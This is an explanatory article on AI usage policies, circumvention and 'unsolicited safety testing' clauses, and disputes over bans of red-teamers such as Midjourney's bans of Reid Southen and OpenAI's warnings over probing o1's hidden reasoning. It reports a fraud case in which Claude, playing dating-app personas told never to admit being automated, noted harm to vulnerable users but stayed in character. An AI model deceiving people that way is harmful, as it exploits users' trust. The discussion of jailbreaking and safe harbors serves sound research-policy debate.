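# Usage policies as safety rules and as shields against unfavorable evidence

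## What usage policies forbid, how they are enforced, and how one rule can serve two purposes

A usage policy, also called an acceptable-use policy, is a company's published list of permitted and forbidden uses of its product. The makers of the best-known AI chatbots all have one: OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude, Google for Gemini and xAI for Grok. All of these policies forbid illegal activity, incitement to violence and the sexual exploitation of children. They also restrict what users may do to the product itself, and commonly forbid getting around its safeguards. Such a rule applies both to people who want a dangerous answer from a chatbot and to people who want to find out whether it will give one.

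Red teaming is deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to learn how it fails. AI companies do it to their own models before release. Outsiders do it too, often without asking, and may break a rule they accepted when they signed up. The company can then close their accounts, threaten to sue, or argue that nobody should rely on evidence that came from a breach. Researchers, artists, journalists and people suing AI companies have all run into some version of this problem, and observers often struggle to tell whether a company was protecting the public or itself.

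### How a list of rules becomes a contract

A usage policy binds users only through the terms of service, which is the contract between the company and the user. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, 2026, a person enters the agreement by using ChatGPT and must then follow the company's usage policies. The usual technique is what lawyers call incorporation by reference, in which the contract names another document and makes its content part of the contract. OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026), which govern a version of ChatGPT for schoolteachers, do this with the words "hereby incorporated by reference." The version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) that took effect on October 8, 2025 likewise defines the contract as including the acceptable-use policy.

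The user therefore agrees in advance to rules that the company can rewrite. Anthropic revises its policy every year. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), dated October 8, described most of the latest changes as clarifications and gave users five weeks before the new text applied. OpenAI posted a revision on October 21 that took effect on November 20. A user who dislikes a change can stop using the product but cannot negotiate the terms.

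### From a refusal to a lawsuit

Enforcement usually starts inside the product, when the model declines a request or a separate filter blocks the answer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, states that running into such a block "does not by itself indicate a violation." Suspicion alone is enough, however, for the company to warn the user or to throttle (slow down), limit, suspend or terminate the account. The policy does not require Anthropic to take these steps in order.

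OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a documentation page for developers, describes how OpenAI can also block a single end user of an app that another developer has built on its models. The developer attaches an identifier to each end user, and after a high-confidence violation OpenAI rejects all later GPT-5 requests that carry that user's identifier. According to the page, OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. After repeated violations, the developer's whole organization can lose access.

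Both companies' consumer terms leave the decision to end an account largely to the company. Anthropic may suspend or terminate an account without notice if it believes a user has breached the terms, and it does not refund subscriptions ended this way. OpenAI may do so if it determines a user breached the terms or the usage policies, or that the use could cause risk or harm to OpenAI or anyone else. Under both sets of terms, users can appeal to the company. Anthropic's terms also allow it to delete the data associated with an account after termination, so a tester who has not saved the conversations elsewhere may lose that evidence along with access to the account.

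The last step is a lawsuit, where the contracts favor the company. OpenAI's terms require private arbitration for most disputes but exempt requests for an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) to stop "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services." OpenAI can therefore go directly to a judge to stop a user, while a user who wants compensation for a wrongful ban must normally go to an arbitrator or a small claims court. The terms also cap what OpenAI owes at the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid over the preceding twelve months, so far as the law allows.

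Anthropic's consumer terms contain no arbitration clause, but users agree in advance that breaking the rules on use would cause irreparable harm. They also agree not to oppose an injunction or demand that Anthropic prove actual damage. A court might not enforce all of this, but a lawyer's letter quoting it may still deter a graduate student from risking a lawsuit.

### What the clauses on testing forbid

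Four documents contain the wording that matters most to outside testers of Claude and ChatGPT.

| Document and effective date | What it forbids | Route to permission |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy, November 12, 2026 | To "bypass or interfere with capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails," jailbreaking included | "Prior authorization from Anthropic" |
| Anthropic, consumer terms, October 8, 2025 | "Bypassing any of our systems or protective measures" | None in the clause |
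| OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), November 20, 2026 | "Unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" | Case-by-case exceptions for "specific partners" |
| OpenAI, consumer terms, January 1, 2026 | To "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" | None in the clause |

Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model produces something its safeguards should prevent. Circumvention clauses are terms that forbid getting around safeguards, and they generally apply regardless of the user's purpose. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot to get a phishing email breaks the same clause as a person who does it to show that phishing emails are easy to get.

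Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires researchers to get Anthropic's authorization before looking for flaws in Claude. The policy's section on computer systems lets them use Claude to test other systems with the owner's permission, or within the scope of a bug bounty program (which pays outsiders for reporting flaws) or a vulnerability disclosure policy. A vulnerability disclosure policy is an organization's public statement of what outsiders may test, how they should report flaws and what protection they get. If a bank's policy covers its website, a researcher may use Claude to look for flaws there without applying to the bank.

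In both cases, the same principle applies, that the owner of the system decides. The cases differ in how the owner can give permission. The clause on Claude's own guardrails includes no mention of standing invitations and no procedure for getting authorization. Anthropic publishes its own disclosure policy, but it is unclear from the clause whether following that policy would count as authorization. The company also runs programs in which verified security and biology professionals can apply for adjusted safeguards.

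The October revision shows that Anthropic can write an exception for testers. The new policy forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward the company's models. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) quotes the company's announcement as exempting "model testing and research" from that rule. The guardrail clause has no such exemption. The cruelty exemption appears in the announcement but not in the policy, and the consumer terms define the agreement as the terms plus whatever they expressly incorporate, so a careful researcher would want the exemption in the policy.

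OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing covers more than a ban on circumventing safeguards would. A researcher who asks ChatGPT ordinary questions about self-harm, phrased as a teenager might phrase them, and records the answers has bypassed no safeguard but has still run a safety test that OpenAI did not solicit. The policy does not define the phrase, which could be read more narrowly as barring people from using ChatGPT to probe other companies' systems uninvited. Elsewhere the same document permits "research" and "model evaluation and benchmarking" within the limits it sets on training rival models. A reader could reasonably conclude that researchers need an invitation to measure how well ChatGPT handles a suicidal user but not how well it does mathematics, though it seems unlikely that anyone at OpenAI intended this distinction.

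Anthropic's consumer terms forbid using the service for conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms." The likely targets are spammers and fraudsters who use the company's name in their schemes. But the clause does not exclude deserved harm, and an accurate report that Claude fails in some embarrassing way also harms the company's reputation. The clause is in the part of the contract for which users agree not to oppose an injunction.

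### What five companies' terms mean for research

The most systematic comparison of these documents is *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), by Davidson, Burnat and colleagues at the University of Bath and Bath Spa University in England. They collected the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek in November 2025. They copied every clause of Anthropic's terms, the most extensive of the five, into a table, then added any clauses that appeared only in the other companies' terms. They sorted the result into fifteen broad categories.

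Anthropic's terms covered all fifteen categories, OpenAI's thirteen, Google's ten, DeepSeek's eight and xAI's seven. Only four categories appeared in all five sets: illegal activity, violence and hate, child safety, and abuse of the platform, which often included rules against breaching guardrails or evading bans. All five companies therefore had rules protecting their own platforms, while several had no specific rule on weapons or on misinformation.

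The group had the most trouble with Google's terms. They found a general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, separate terms for the Gemini API, and broader terms for Google's APIs, but it was unclear which applied to what. They also judged Google's clauses broad and vague. xAI's terms focused more on who owns the generated content and less on harmful uses.

Davidson and colleagues found that usage policies hinder research well beyond jailbreaking. OpenAI forbids predicting a person's risk of committing a crime from personal traits alone, which would rule out some work on online warning signs of terrorism. Anthropic forbids systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, although emotion and sentiment are standard subjects in social science. Rules against passing a chatbot off as a human conflict with psychology experiments that depend on that deception.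 OpenAI also required users to get its approval for national security and intelligence uses, after a review, but the group found no direct link to a procedure for requesting it. All of these restrictions remain in the November 2026 texts, and OpenAI has since added law enforcement to the uses that need its approval.

The group wrote that guardrail research, "red-teaming or not, would be prohibited despite its importance." This is slightly too strong for Anthropic, whose current clause allows such research with prior authorization, and for OpenAI, which grants exceptions to chosen partners. It is accurate for researchers who have neither authorization nor an exception, and these are the researchers whose independence is least in doubt.

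They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum to the terms that would explicitly permit bona fide research, including research on sensitive topics, if it has appropriate ethical oversight. The addendum could follow existing academic licenses for software and datasets. Universities could adopt this easily because they already have ethics boards, but newspapers, illustrators and plaintiffs' lawyers generally do not, so the addendum would leave out many of the people who have ended up in disputes. Contractual permission also would not by itself stop an automated system from suspending an account, which is why AI researchers calling for safe harbors have asked for protection from bans as well as lawsuits.

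The comparison covers only wording. The group did not interview affected researchers or count how often any company enforced a clause against one. This limit matters because a strict clause that nobody enforces may do little harm beyond making cautious people more cautious, while a vague clause can do a great deal of harm if a company wants to use it.

### What the rules protect against

These questions are difficult because the rules serve a purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and one of them shows very clearly why account bans are useful.

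A China-based app studio used Claude to build more than twenty dating apps and to pose as people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 personas chatting with at least 25,000 users, who believed they were talking to humans because the studio advertised the apps that way. Users paid for further messages with in-app coins. The studio instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated, and its software tracked which users had begun to suspect. Claude could not fake video calls, so the studio hired real people for those and mixed them into the same feed, at roughly one for every three personas.

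Claude's refusals did not stop this. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and neither the fraud nor the payments were visible in any single conversation, so someone had to look at the accounts as a group. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning noted the harm, including to users who had disclosed serious illness, but the model stayed in character. Anthropic banned the accounts, including those of the studio's employees, and passed information to other AI companies and to Apple and Google. If the policy had given users a right to operate until the company proved fraud in court, the victims would have kept paying in the meantime.

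The report also explains why a company might hesitate to take a tester's word, since an attacker can easily claim in an appeal to have been only testing. One attacker, whom Anthropic linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he or she was robbing. If that is true, two of the victims had also paid the thief for security research.

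The biology cases in the report are harder. Anthropic banned accounts belonging to or serving working scientists, some of whom were planning experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and wrote of them, "We do not assert that they intended harm." In two cases the researchers were redesigning venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims, and Anthropic's classifier had let most of the work through by design. Anthropic said it banned those users for evading its limits on which countries it serves. That was a real violation and much easier to establish than a dangerous intention, but the cases are in the report because of the toxins. A company can properly examine an account for one reason and close it under a different rule, so an outsider who sees only the cited rule learns little about the motive.

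Bans also work best on the people who are easiest to identify. In another of the biology cases, the operator of a banned reselling platform returned within days under new identities. A professor who works under her own name cannot do the same without breaking another rule, since Anthropic forbids using a different account to get around a ban.

All of this comes from Anthropic's own account of its enforcement. The company chose the cases, which it calls notable rather than typical, and withheld identifying details in the biology section, so outsiders can't easily check them. The cases show that the rules stop real harm, but not how often they also stop activity that isn't harmful.

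### Shield use, and three questions for each dispute

Shield use means relying on a policy in a way that blocks, punishes or discredits evidence unfavorable to the company, whether or not anyone intends that effect. For example, an automated system might suspend a researcher in the middle of a study that nobody at the company knew about, and the evidence would still be missing. The term therefore does not imply bad faith, and a single ban can both protect the public and shield the company.

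Suppose two people each open twenty accounts and jailbreak a chatbot several hundred times to get phishing emails. One sends the emails, while the other publishes a table of how often the safeguards failed. The second person is doing good-faith research, which means testing done to find and report flaws in a way designed to avoid harm to others. Both have broken the same clauses, and their activity may look identical in the company's logs. Because the rule doesn't distinguish between them, a judgment about its use has to rest on the circumstances. The relevant ones can be identified with three questions.

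Circumvention clauses prevent serious harm in general, as the dating apps show, but a company that invokes one against a particular tester should be able to name the harm that this tester's conduct threatened. Sometimes it can. Others can copy a published jailbreak that still works, and a tester who collects other users' private data injures people who never agreed to take part. If the only harm anyone can identify is embarrassment, the company can't justify enforcing the clause as protection.

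Nobody can directly observe whether the company would have enforced the rule if the findings had been flattering, so the evidence has to be indirect. Relevant evidence includes whether the company had tolerated the same methods from others, whether it acted before or after it learned the results, and whether it has publicized favorable results obtained in the same way. Uniform enforcement counts in the company's favor but isn't conclusive, because a rule that stops all outside testing also stops any unfavorable findings that testing would have produced.

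Enforcement can stop the testing, the publication, or the use of the evidence. Closing an account prevents further tests but leaves the researcher free to publish existing results. A legal threat can keep finished work from being published at all. Once the evidence is public, a company can still argue in court that the other side obtained it by breaking the terms, so that a judge or jury will discount it. The justification for a rule weakens at each later stage. Stopping a test may prevent a dangerous output, but by the time the findings are in print or before a court, the model has already produced that output. A company that still relies on the rule must then point to some other harm, such as the spread of a method that attackers could copy.

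## Midjourney's bans and the researchers' call for protection

Midjourney, a San Francisco company, sells subscriptions to an image generator that makes pictures from typed descriptions, called prompts. On December 21, 2023, it released a test version of its sixth model. Someone soon sent Reid Southen, a film artist who had worked on *The Matrix Resurrections* and *The Hunger Games*, a picture that another user had made by asking for the Joker from the 2019 film. Southen laid it over a frame from the film and found the two almost identical. He opened an account to see what else the model would copy and posted the results as he went. Midjourney banned him within twelve hours, he told Plunkett in a June 2025 interview, in *Disney's Big AI Lawsuit Includes Some Very Damning Images*.

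### Fewer and fewer words

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, contacted Southen almost at once, and they continued the tests together. They published their findings as *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024. They began with short prompts that named a film, such as *Avengers: Infinity War*, and got near-copies of actual shots. When they left out the names of films and characters, Midjourney still drew Darth Vader, Luke Skywalker and the Mandalorian. In the end, the single word "screencap" produced pictures closely resembling frames from many films.

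The later prompts matter more because someone who types "screencap" has not asked for any particular film and may not recognize what comes back, whereas someone who asks for a frame from a Marvel film presumably knows that Marvel owns it. The pair found hundreds of recognizable characters in two weeks. They also got near-copies of famous characters from DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, in one test with only the words "animated toys". These results show that the models could produce copies when the prompt did not request them, but not how often ordinary customers received copies.

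Southen opened more accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney closed those too. He counts three bans, with no explanation and no refunds. Marcus wrote at the time that the company had also wiped Southen's history, and took this as a sign of "consciousness of guilt". A more ordinary explanation for the later bans is that Midjourney's terms allowed each person only one account. That explanation fits the first ban less well, but the terms also let the company ban anyone "at any time, and for any reason", so it did not need to cite a rule that Southen had broken.

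### What was new in the terms

According to Marcus and Southen, Midjourney also changed its terms just before Christmas. A new sentence barred customers from using the service "to try to violate the intellectual property rights of others" and threatened legal action or a permanent ban if they did. Southen says the change came after his first ban. The two men objected that the sentence could discourage or even rule out red teaming, a few months after several large AI companies had promised the White House they would support it.

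Another clause, which got more attention, said that if a customer knowingly infringed someone's rights and that cost Midjourney money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." The Decoder's *Midjourney will "find you and collect that money"* (2023) presented this as a passage Midjourney had added after the complaints. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues quoted it in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) as evidence that AI companies had begun using their terms to deter research into copyright.

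But the clause already existed sixteen months before Southen's tests. Heidorn's *Are you looking for a history of the Midjourney Terms of Service?* reproduces the terms of August 28, 2022, which contain the threat in almost the same words, so Midjourney can't have written it in response to him. The 2022 text does not contain the sentence about trying to violate others' rights, which fits Marcus and Southen's account of what changed. The suspicion of retaliation therefore has to rest on the bans and on that sentence, which is much milder than the clause that made headlines.

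### Why the company had something to fear

Midjourney can be sued when its customers infringe copyright. If someone sells posters of a generated Darth Vader, Disney may sue both the seller and Midjourney. An undated legal blog post, *Yes, you can be sued by Midjourney for copyright infringement*, points out that clauses like Midjourney's are common on platforms that host users' content, and that Midjourney's was lenient in one respect. US copyright law can hold people liable for infringement they did not intend, but Midjourney threatened to recover its losses only from those who infringed knowingly.

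Creative Commons' *Style, Copyright, and Generative AI Part 2* (2023) explains the liability at stake. Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, US courts can hold one party responsible for another's infringement if it could supervise and control the infringer's conduct and had an "obvious and direct" financial benefit from it. Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the sharing licenses, argued that image generators should usually not be liable, because they cannot in practice prevent every infringing use and they earn the same from a customer whatever the customer makes. It also counted Midjourney's terms in the company's favor because they discouraged infringement. Such a rule can thus help a company in court even if the company seldom enforces it, and Midjourney had a sound reason to want one whether or not Southen had ever opened an account.

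That reason applies poorly to Southen. He was publishing the pictures as criticism, next to the originals, and the main danger they posed to Midjourney was that a film studio might see them, which he told Plunkett was his "ultimate goal". A threat against people who knowingly infringe also does nothing about the "screencap" result, where the model does the copying and the customer may not know about it.

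### The studios' lawsuit

On June 11, 2025, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in a federal court in California. Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*, describes the suit as the first by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company. According to Plunkett, letters exchanged before the suit cite Marcus and Southen's article several times, and their images feature prominently in the case despite the three bans. Georgetown Law lists the familiar prompts "popular movie screencap" and "animated toys" among those in the complaint, and regards the generic prompts as perhaps the most damning part of it.

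Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) also uses Midjourney's rules as evidence against the company. The studios' main claim is that Midjourney itself does the copying. If a court finds that customers do it, the studios argue that Midjourney is vicariously liable because it can control what customers do. As proof, they cite that it already blocks prompts for violence and nudity and that its terms let it cut off repeat infringers. Banning customers for infringement reduces a company's legal exposure in one way but may increase it in another, because each ban shows that the company could have acted against other customers too.

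The studios dismissed the rule on repeat infringers as "lip service". When they searched Midjourney's own public gallery for Darth Vader, Shrek or the Minions, they found pages of pictures, and they say the gallery also showed the prompts customers had used. These are one side's allegations, and the searches date from about eighteen months after Southen's bans. Still, they are the best available evidence on whether Midjourney would have acted against him if his results had been flattering. If the company displayed customers' pictures of Darth Vader, it is hard to believe that it banned Southen for his pictures alone. His differed from the customers' in that he published them with an accusation.

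### Fake arrests and fake affairs

Another of Midjourney's bans is easier to defend. In March 2023, when New York prosecutors seemed about to indict Donald Trump, Eliot Higgins used Midjourney to depict the arrest. Higgins founded Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists who work from publicly available material. He posted 50 images on Twitter, showing Trump from a struggle with the police to life in prison, and they spread quickly. The Washington Examiner reported that Midjourney banned him within 24 hours. Higgins said only that he appeared to have been banned, according to BuzzFeed News, which got no immediate comment from the company. Midjourney also blocked the word "arrested" in prompts.

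Higgins was not testing Midjourney, and said, "I didn't intend to do any clever criticism." His post made clear that he was making pictures while waiting for Trump's arrest, but anyone could copy an image without the caption, in a week when millions of people expected that news. The Decoder noted that Midjourney's latest model had largely fixed the misshapen hands that used to show such pictures were fake. Lajka and Marcelo (2023), in *That photo of Trump being tackled by police isn’t what you think*, covered the images for the Associated Press as a case of AI disinformation. Midjourney could therefore point to a harm to others, and the ban suppressed no findings about its product. But the ban came too late to stop the images, and the block on "arrested" also affected people with harmless reasons to use the word.

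A case from two months later falls in between. A creator named Brown made realistic pictures that appeared to show American politicians, including Joe Biden and Ron DeSantis, cheating on their wives. He called the series "AI will revolutionize the blackmail industry", so he was plainly giving a warning, but he was also circulating fake compromising pictures of real people. Futurism reported that Midjourney banned him only after he had posted them on Reddit. Midjourney may have been reacting to bad publicity, or it may not review what customers make until somebody complains. The timing fits both explanations equally well, and nobody outside the company can tell which is right.

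The company has since put some of its objections in writing, so someone planning a series like Higgins's can read them beforehand. The terms of August 2022 had five community guidelines, none about deception or politics. Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since May 27, forbid deceiving anyone with the images, misleading people about where they came from, and making them for political campaigns.

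### Two kinds of safe harbor

Southen's experience was one of the main examples in the proposal that Longpre and colleagues published on March 5, 2024. Southen was also one of its 23 authors. Most of them were academic researchers who test AI systems, so they were asking for protections they would use themselves. An open letter supporting the proposal gathered more than 350 signatures.

Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies and their main systems: OpenAI (GPT-4), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude 2), Meta (Llama 2), Inflection (the chatbot Pi), Cohere (Command) and Midjourney (version 6). All seven published a usage policy, but they offered little on the points that matter most to an outside tester.

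| What the group looked for | Companies that had it in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Access to more than the model's final output | OpenAI, Meta |
| A detailed account of how the company enforces its rules | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Reasons given to a user whose request the company blocks | Google and Inflection, in part |
| A way to appeal | OpenAI, Inflection, Midjourney |
| A legal safe harbor for research on the model's behavior | None in full; OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in part |

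Such a comparison can show only a little. Midjourney is in the fourth row, for example, but Southen says he never learned what he had supposedly done wrong. Cohere had no safe harbor, but its policy allowed deliberate attacks on its model if testers reported any forbidden output immediately.

A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue, or support the prosecution of, people who test within stated rules. Several companies already made such promises to security researchers who look for conventional flaws, such as a way into other people's accounts. The group wanted them to cover any behavior that the usage policy forbids, so that getting a model to produce hate speech, in order to show that it can, would qualify. The company would waive the terms that stand in the way. It would also give up claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which punishes access to computers without authorization,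 and under the part of US copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. (Others had already asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the latter.)

In return, testers would report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days, and leave other people's data alone. Whether testers had followed these rules would be judged afterward by what they had done, so researchers would not need to be on an approved list and attackers could not gain protection by claiming to be researchers. The group's main condition was that the company must not be the only judge. Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester had acted in good faith, and a promise on those terms gives little protection to someone whose findings have just embarrassed the company. Some images are also illegal to generate for any purpose, and only governments can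 protect testers from criminal charges.

Midjourney had banned Southen rather than sued him, and bans are the problem a technical safe harbor addresses. Under one, a company promises not to suspend or restrict accounts for testing within the rules. This is much harder to design than protection from lawsuits, because the company has to tell researchers from attackers while both are still at work. The group proposed that universities, nonprofits or a public body such as the National AI Research Resource, a US government program that gives researchers computing power, do much of this screening. Each organization would approve researchers, give them access through the organization's own keys, and answer for any misuse. Meta had done something similar with social media data, using the University of Michigan as the intermediary. The group acknowledged that a company could choose only a few partners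 and leave out the critical ones.

They proposed a fair appeals process instead. Researchers would register their plans in advance, including the forbidden topics they meant to explore. If the company's systems flagged an account, staff would check whether its owner belonged to a recognized institution, whether the activity matched the plan, and whether the researcher had followed the disclosure rules. Appeals would be heard within about 30 days, ideally by an independent reviewer.

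Southen would probably have failed this test. He was a freelance artist with no institutional backing, he started within about a day of the model's release, and he posted his results immediately. A period of confidentiality is the hardest requirement to apply to his case. It makes sense for a jailbreak, since the company can fix the flaw before others exploit it. But Southen was collecting evidence that Midjourney had trained on films, and advance notice would mainly have given the company time to block the prompts that revealed it. Marcus and Southen expected it to block "screencap" as soon as they published. The proposal is better suited to people who want to help a company fix its product than to people who want to show that the company has done something wrong.

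### Why not simply apply for access?

OpenAI already offered outside researchers subsidized credits, and Anthropic had a limited early-access program. Longpre and colleagues welcomed these programs but did not think they could replace independent access, chiefly because the companies choose who gets in. Researchers had a "strong impression" that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Others applied, never heard back, and had to choose between waiting indefinitely and breaking the rules. Even a well-intentioned program will tend to favor researchers whose work the company likes, and those admitted have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

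The paper also reports that some researchers chose milder topics than the ones they thought important, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Many preferred to study Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run on their own machines, with no account to lose. This is a sensible way to avoid a ban, but it means less research on some of the most widely used products.

The argument is stronger than the evidence for it, which comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. The authors acknowledged that this sample left out anyone too worried to start such research. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often, but they withheld nearly all the details to protect the people involved. They also wrote that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. The named case that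 readers can examine is Southen's, and Midjourney had no access program to apply to.

### What the companies changed

In late January 2024, before the proposal was published, OpenAI read a draft and expanded its legal safe harbor beyond conventional security research to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The researchers called this the closest thing to a full legal safe harbor among the seven companies, although its scope remained unclear. The word "academic" seems to exclude artists and journalists. OpenAI did not answer the researchers' email asking how its usage policy treated research.

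OpenAI later added its ban on "unsolicited safety testing" to the usage policy, and it remains in the version of November 20, 2026. Unless the company considers testing under its safe harbor to be solicited, the ban withdraws much of what the 2024 revision gave researchers.

Anthropic has moved slightly toward the researchers' position. It prohibited "adversarial testing" of its models in 2023 but now allows people to test Claude's guardrails with prior authorization. The company still decides who gets authorization, the arrangement Longpre and colleagues wanted to replace. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's usage policy promises to leave a good-faith tester's account open, so the technical safe harbor has made less progress than the legal one. Google offered neither kind of safe harbor in early 2024, and Davidson and colleagues still found its terms unclear in late 2025.

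Midjourney has dropped its threat to come and find people. Its 2026 terms instead require customers to indemnify the company, meaning to cover its losses and legal fees, for any third party's claim arising from their use of the service. This covers more than the old threat because the word "knowingly" has been removed. The terms still include the December 2023 sentence about violating others' rights, the limit of one account per person, and the company's right to ban anyone for any reason. If an artist repeated Southen's tests today and a studio sued over the resulting pictures, Midjourney could, as far as the law allows, recover its losses and legal fees from the artist.

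## OpenAI's warnings and bans over model reasoning and reverse engineering

In September 2024, OpenAI began warning ChatGPT users who asked its newest models, o1-preview and o1-mini, about their reasoning. These models worked through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI showed users a filtered version of those steps and hid the full text, known as the chain of thought. It emailed people who tried to see more, telling them to "halt this activity" and warning that after further violations they could lose access to "GPT-4o with Reasoning", its internal name for o1.

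### Warnings over the words "reasoning trace"

One recipient was Marco Figueroa, a security researcher at Mozilla, who complained on Twitter about the email after trying to jailbreak the model, according to 80 Level's *OpenAI threatens people who try to probe new ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's terms plainly covered what he was doing, but other users got warnings for much less. PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity* quotes a user called thebes, who reported getting the warning for any prompt that contained the words "reasoning trace". Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI, got a warning after telling the model not to reveal anything about its reasoning trace. Two users' posts can't establish how OpenAI's filter worked, but since Goodside had asked for what OpenAI wanted, the filter probably reacted to the phrase itself.

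OpenAI said it had hidden the chain of thought after weighing several factors, including user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, explains that monitoring would be of little use if OpenAI trained the model to keep its reasoning presentable. But without that training the reasoning may contain unsafe material, so OpenAI preferred not to show it to customers. The competitive worry was distillation, in which a rival trains a smaller and cheaper model on a larger model's output. OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of building its R1 model this way.

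These are good reasons to hide the text by default, but they do less to justify threatening people who ask about it. Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI's Latest Threats Make a Mockery of Its Claims to Openness* (2024) makes roughly this argument. The center, an advocacy group that wanted mandatory safety testing, suggested that OpenAI could at most ask curious users to sign a waiver accepting the risk of seeing inappropriate content. A waiver would address the unsafe material but not distillation, since a rival could sign one too. The warnings are therefore easiest to justify as a way to keep a trade secret, which serves a legitimate business interest but doesn't protect the public from harm.

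Outsiders also had a serious reason to examine the models' reasoning. The center pointed out that only OpenAI's safety staff and its outside evaluators could read the chain of thought. One of those evaluators, the nonprofit METR, could not, in the time it had access, confidently put an upper limit on how autonomously the models could act. OpenAI had written that the reasoning might not be "fully legible and faithful in the future or even now". Figueroa, Goodside and thebes all reported warnings, not bans, but a warning might well be enough to stop a researcher who depends on ChatGPT for other work.

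### Bans for taking apart a television

The disputes of autumn 2026 were about reverse engineering other companies' products. Reverse engineering means figuring out how a finished device or program works, often by decompiling it, which turns machine code back into code a person can read. A tool called Reverse Engineer Anything made it easy to have a coding agent (an AI model that writes and runs code on its own) do this, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. Koebler (2026), in *Reverse Engineer Anything*, describes people installing new operating systems on their smart TVs and reviving gadgets their makers had abandoned. Within weeks, some of these users ran into blocks.

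In the best-documented case, a security researcher who posts as log4j used Codex on a 2025 Samsung television. On October 23, two days after publishing the work, log4j wrote that OpenAI had banned the account for "cyber abuse", which cost the researcher about $500 in credit. log4j insisted that the work was "only local reverse engineering" and had never involved exploiting vulnerabilities. VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) lists two more complaints. On October 12, a Chinese-speaking user reported losing a four-year-old account after trying the tool with Codex, and on November 2, a developer reported a cyber-abuse warning after a security review of their own code.

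OpenAI's most direct response came from an engineer, Tarun Gogineni, who replied to complaints on X on October 26. He called the blocks "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", wrote that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and added, "it's getting fixed".

On November 3, log4j posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologized, said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, and restored access. In *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) took the reversal as official permission to reverse engineer anything for non-malicious purposes. But the email, as Phoenix described it, mentioned neither reverse engineering nor a policy change.

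There is little evidence of a wider fix. The only known reinstatement is log4j's, and the evidence for it is log4j's own screenshot. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had restricted. The developer's warning of November 2 came a week after Gogineni promised a fix. On November 11, Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*, still found no official statement from the company. Gogineni's post confirms that mistaken blocks were happening, but only OpenAI and each banned user know what that user had asked Codex to do.

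### What happened to Claude users

Claude users complained of refusals, but the reports of bans concern only OpenAI. Anthropic runs automated classifiers on its newer models, mainly to catch dangerous requests in cybersecurity and biology. According to Cornelißen, when a classifier flags a request to Fable or Opus 5.5 in Claude Code as cybersecurity-related, the system reruns it on an older model, Opus 4.8, and the session stays on that model until the user switches back. Anthropic describes this in its documentation as "expected routing for these domains, not an account flag."

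Users have been reporting false alarms since September. One of them was analyzing a network driver for their own 3D printer. Anthropic's usage policy allows security research on systems the user owns, but as Cornelißen points out, a classifier works only from the task and cannot determine who owns the printer. Rerouting limits the damage from such a mistake. The printer's owner is interrupted and moved to a weaker model that can still do the job, whereas log4j lost the whole account for eleven days.

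Koebler saw the blocks at both companies as big AI corporations protecting other big corporations from customers who want control of their own devices. He cited the closure of Decomp.wtf, a tool for decompiling games, as part of the same trend. But VPNLab found that the tool's author attributed the closure to objections from other people who decompile games, not to pressure from an AI company. OpenAI's cyber-abuse notices also went to people whose work threatened no manufacturer. On OpenAI's forum, tanwe describes in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive* losing an account after pasting in the résumés of candidates for security jobs, which contained phrases like "exploit development". In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, horiyuko157 describes getting a warning after writing ordinary web pages. Nobody outside OpenAI can check these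 accounts, but if they are true, an overly sensitive detector explains the pattern better than a plan to protect Samsung does.

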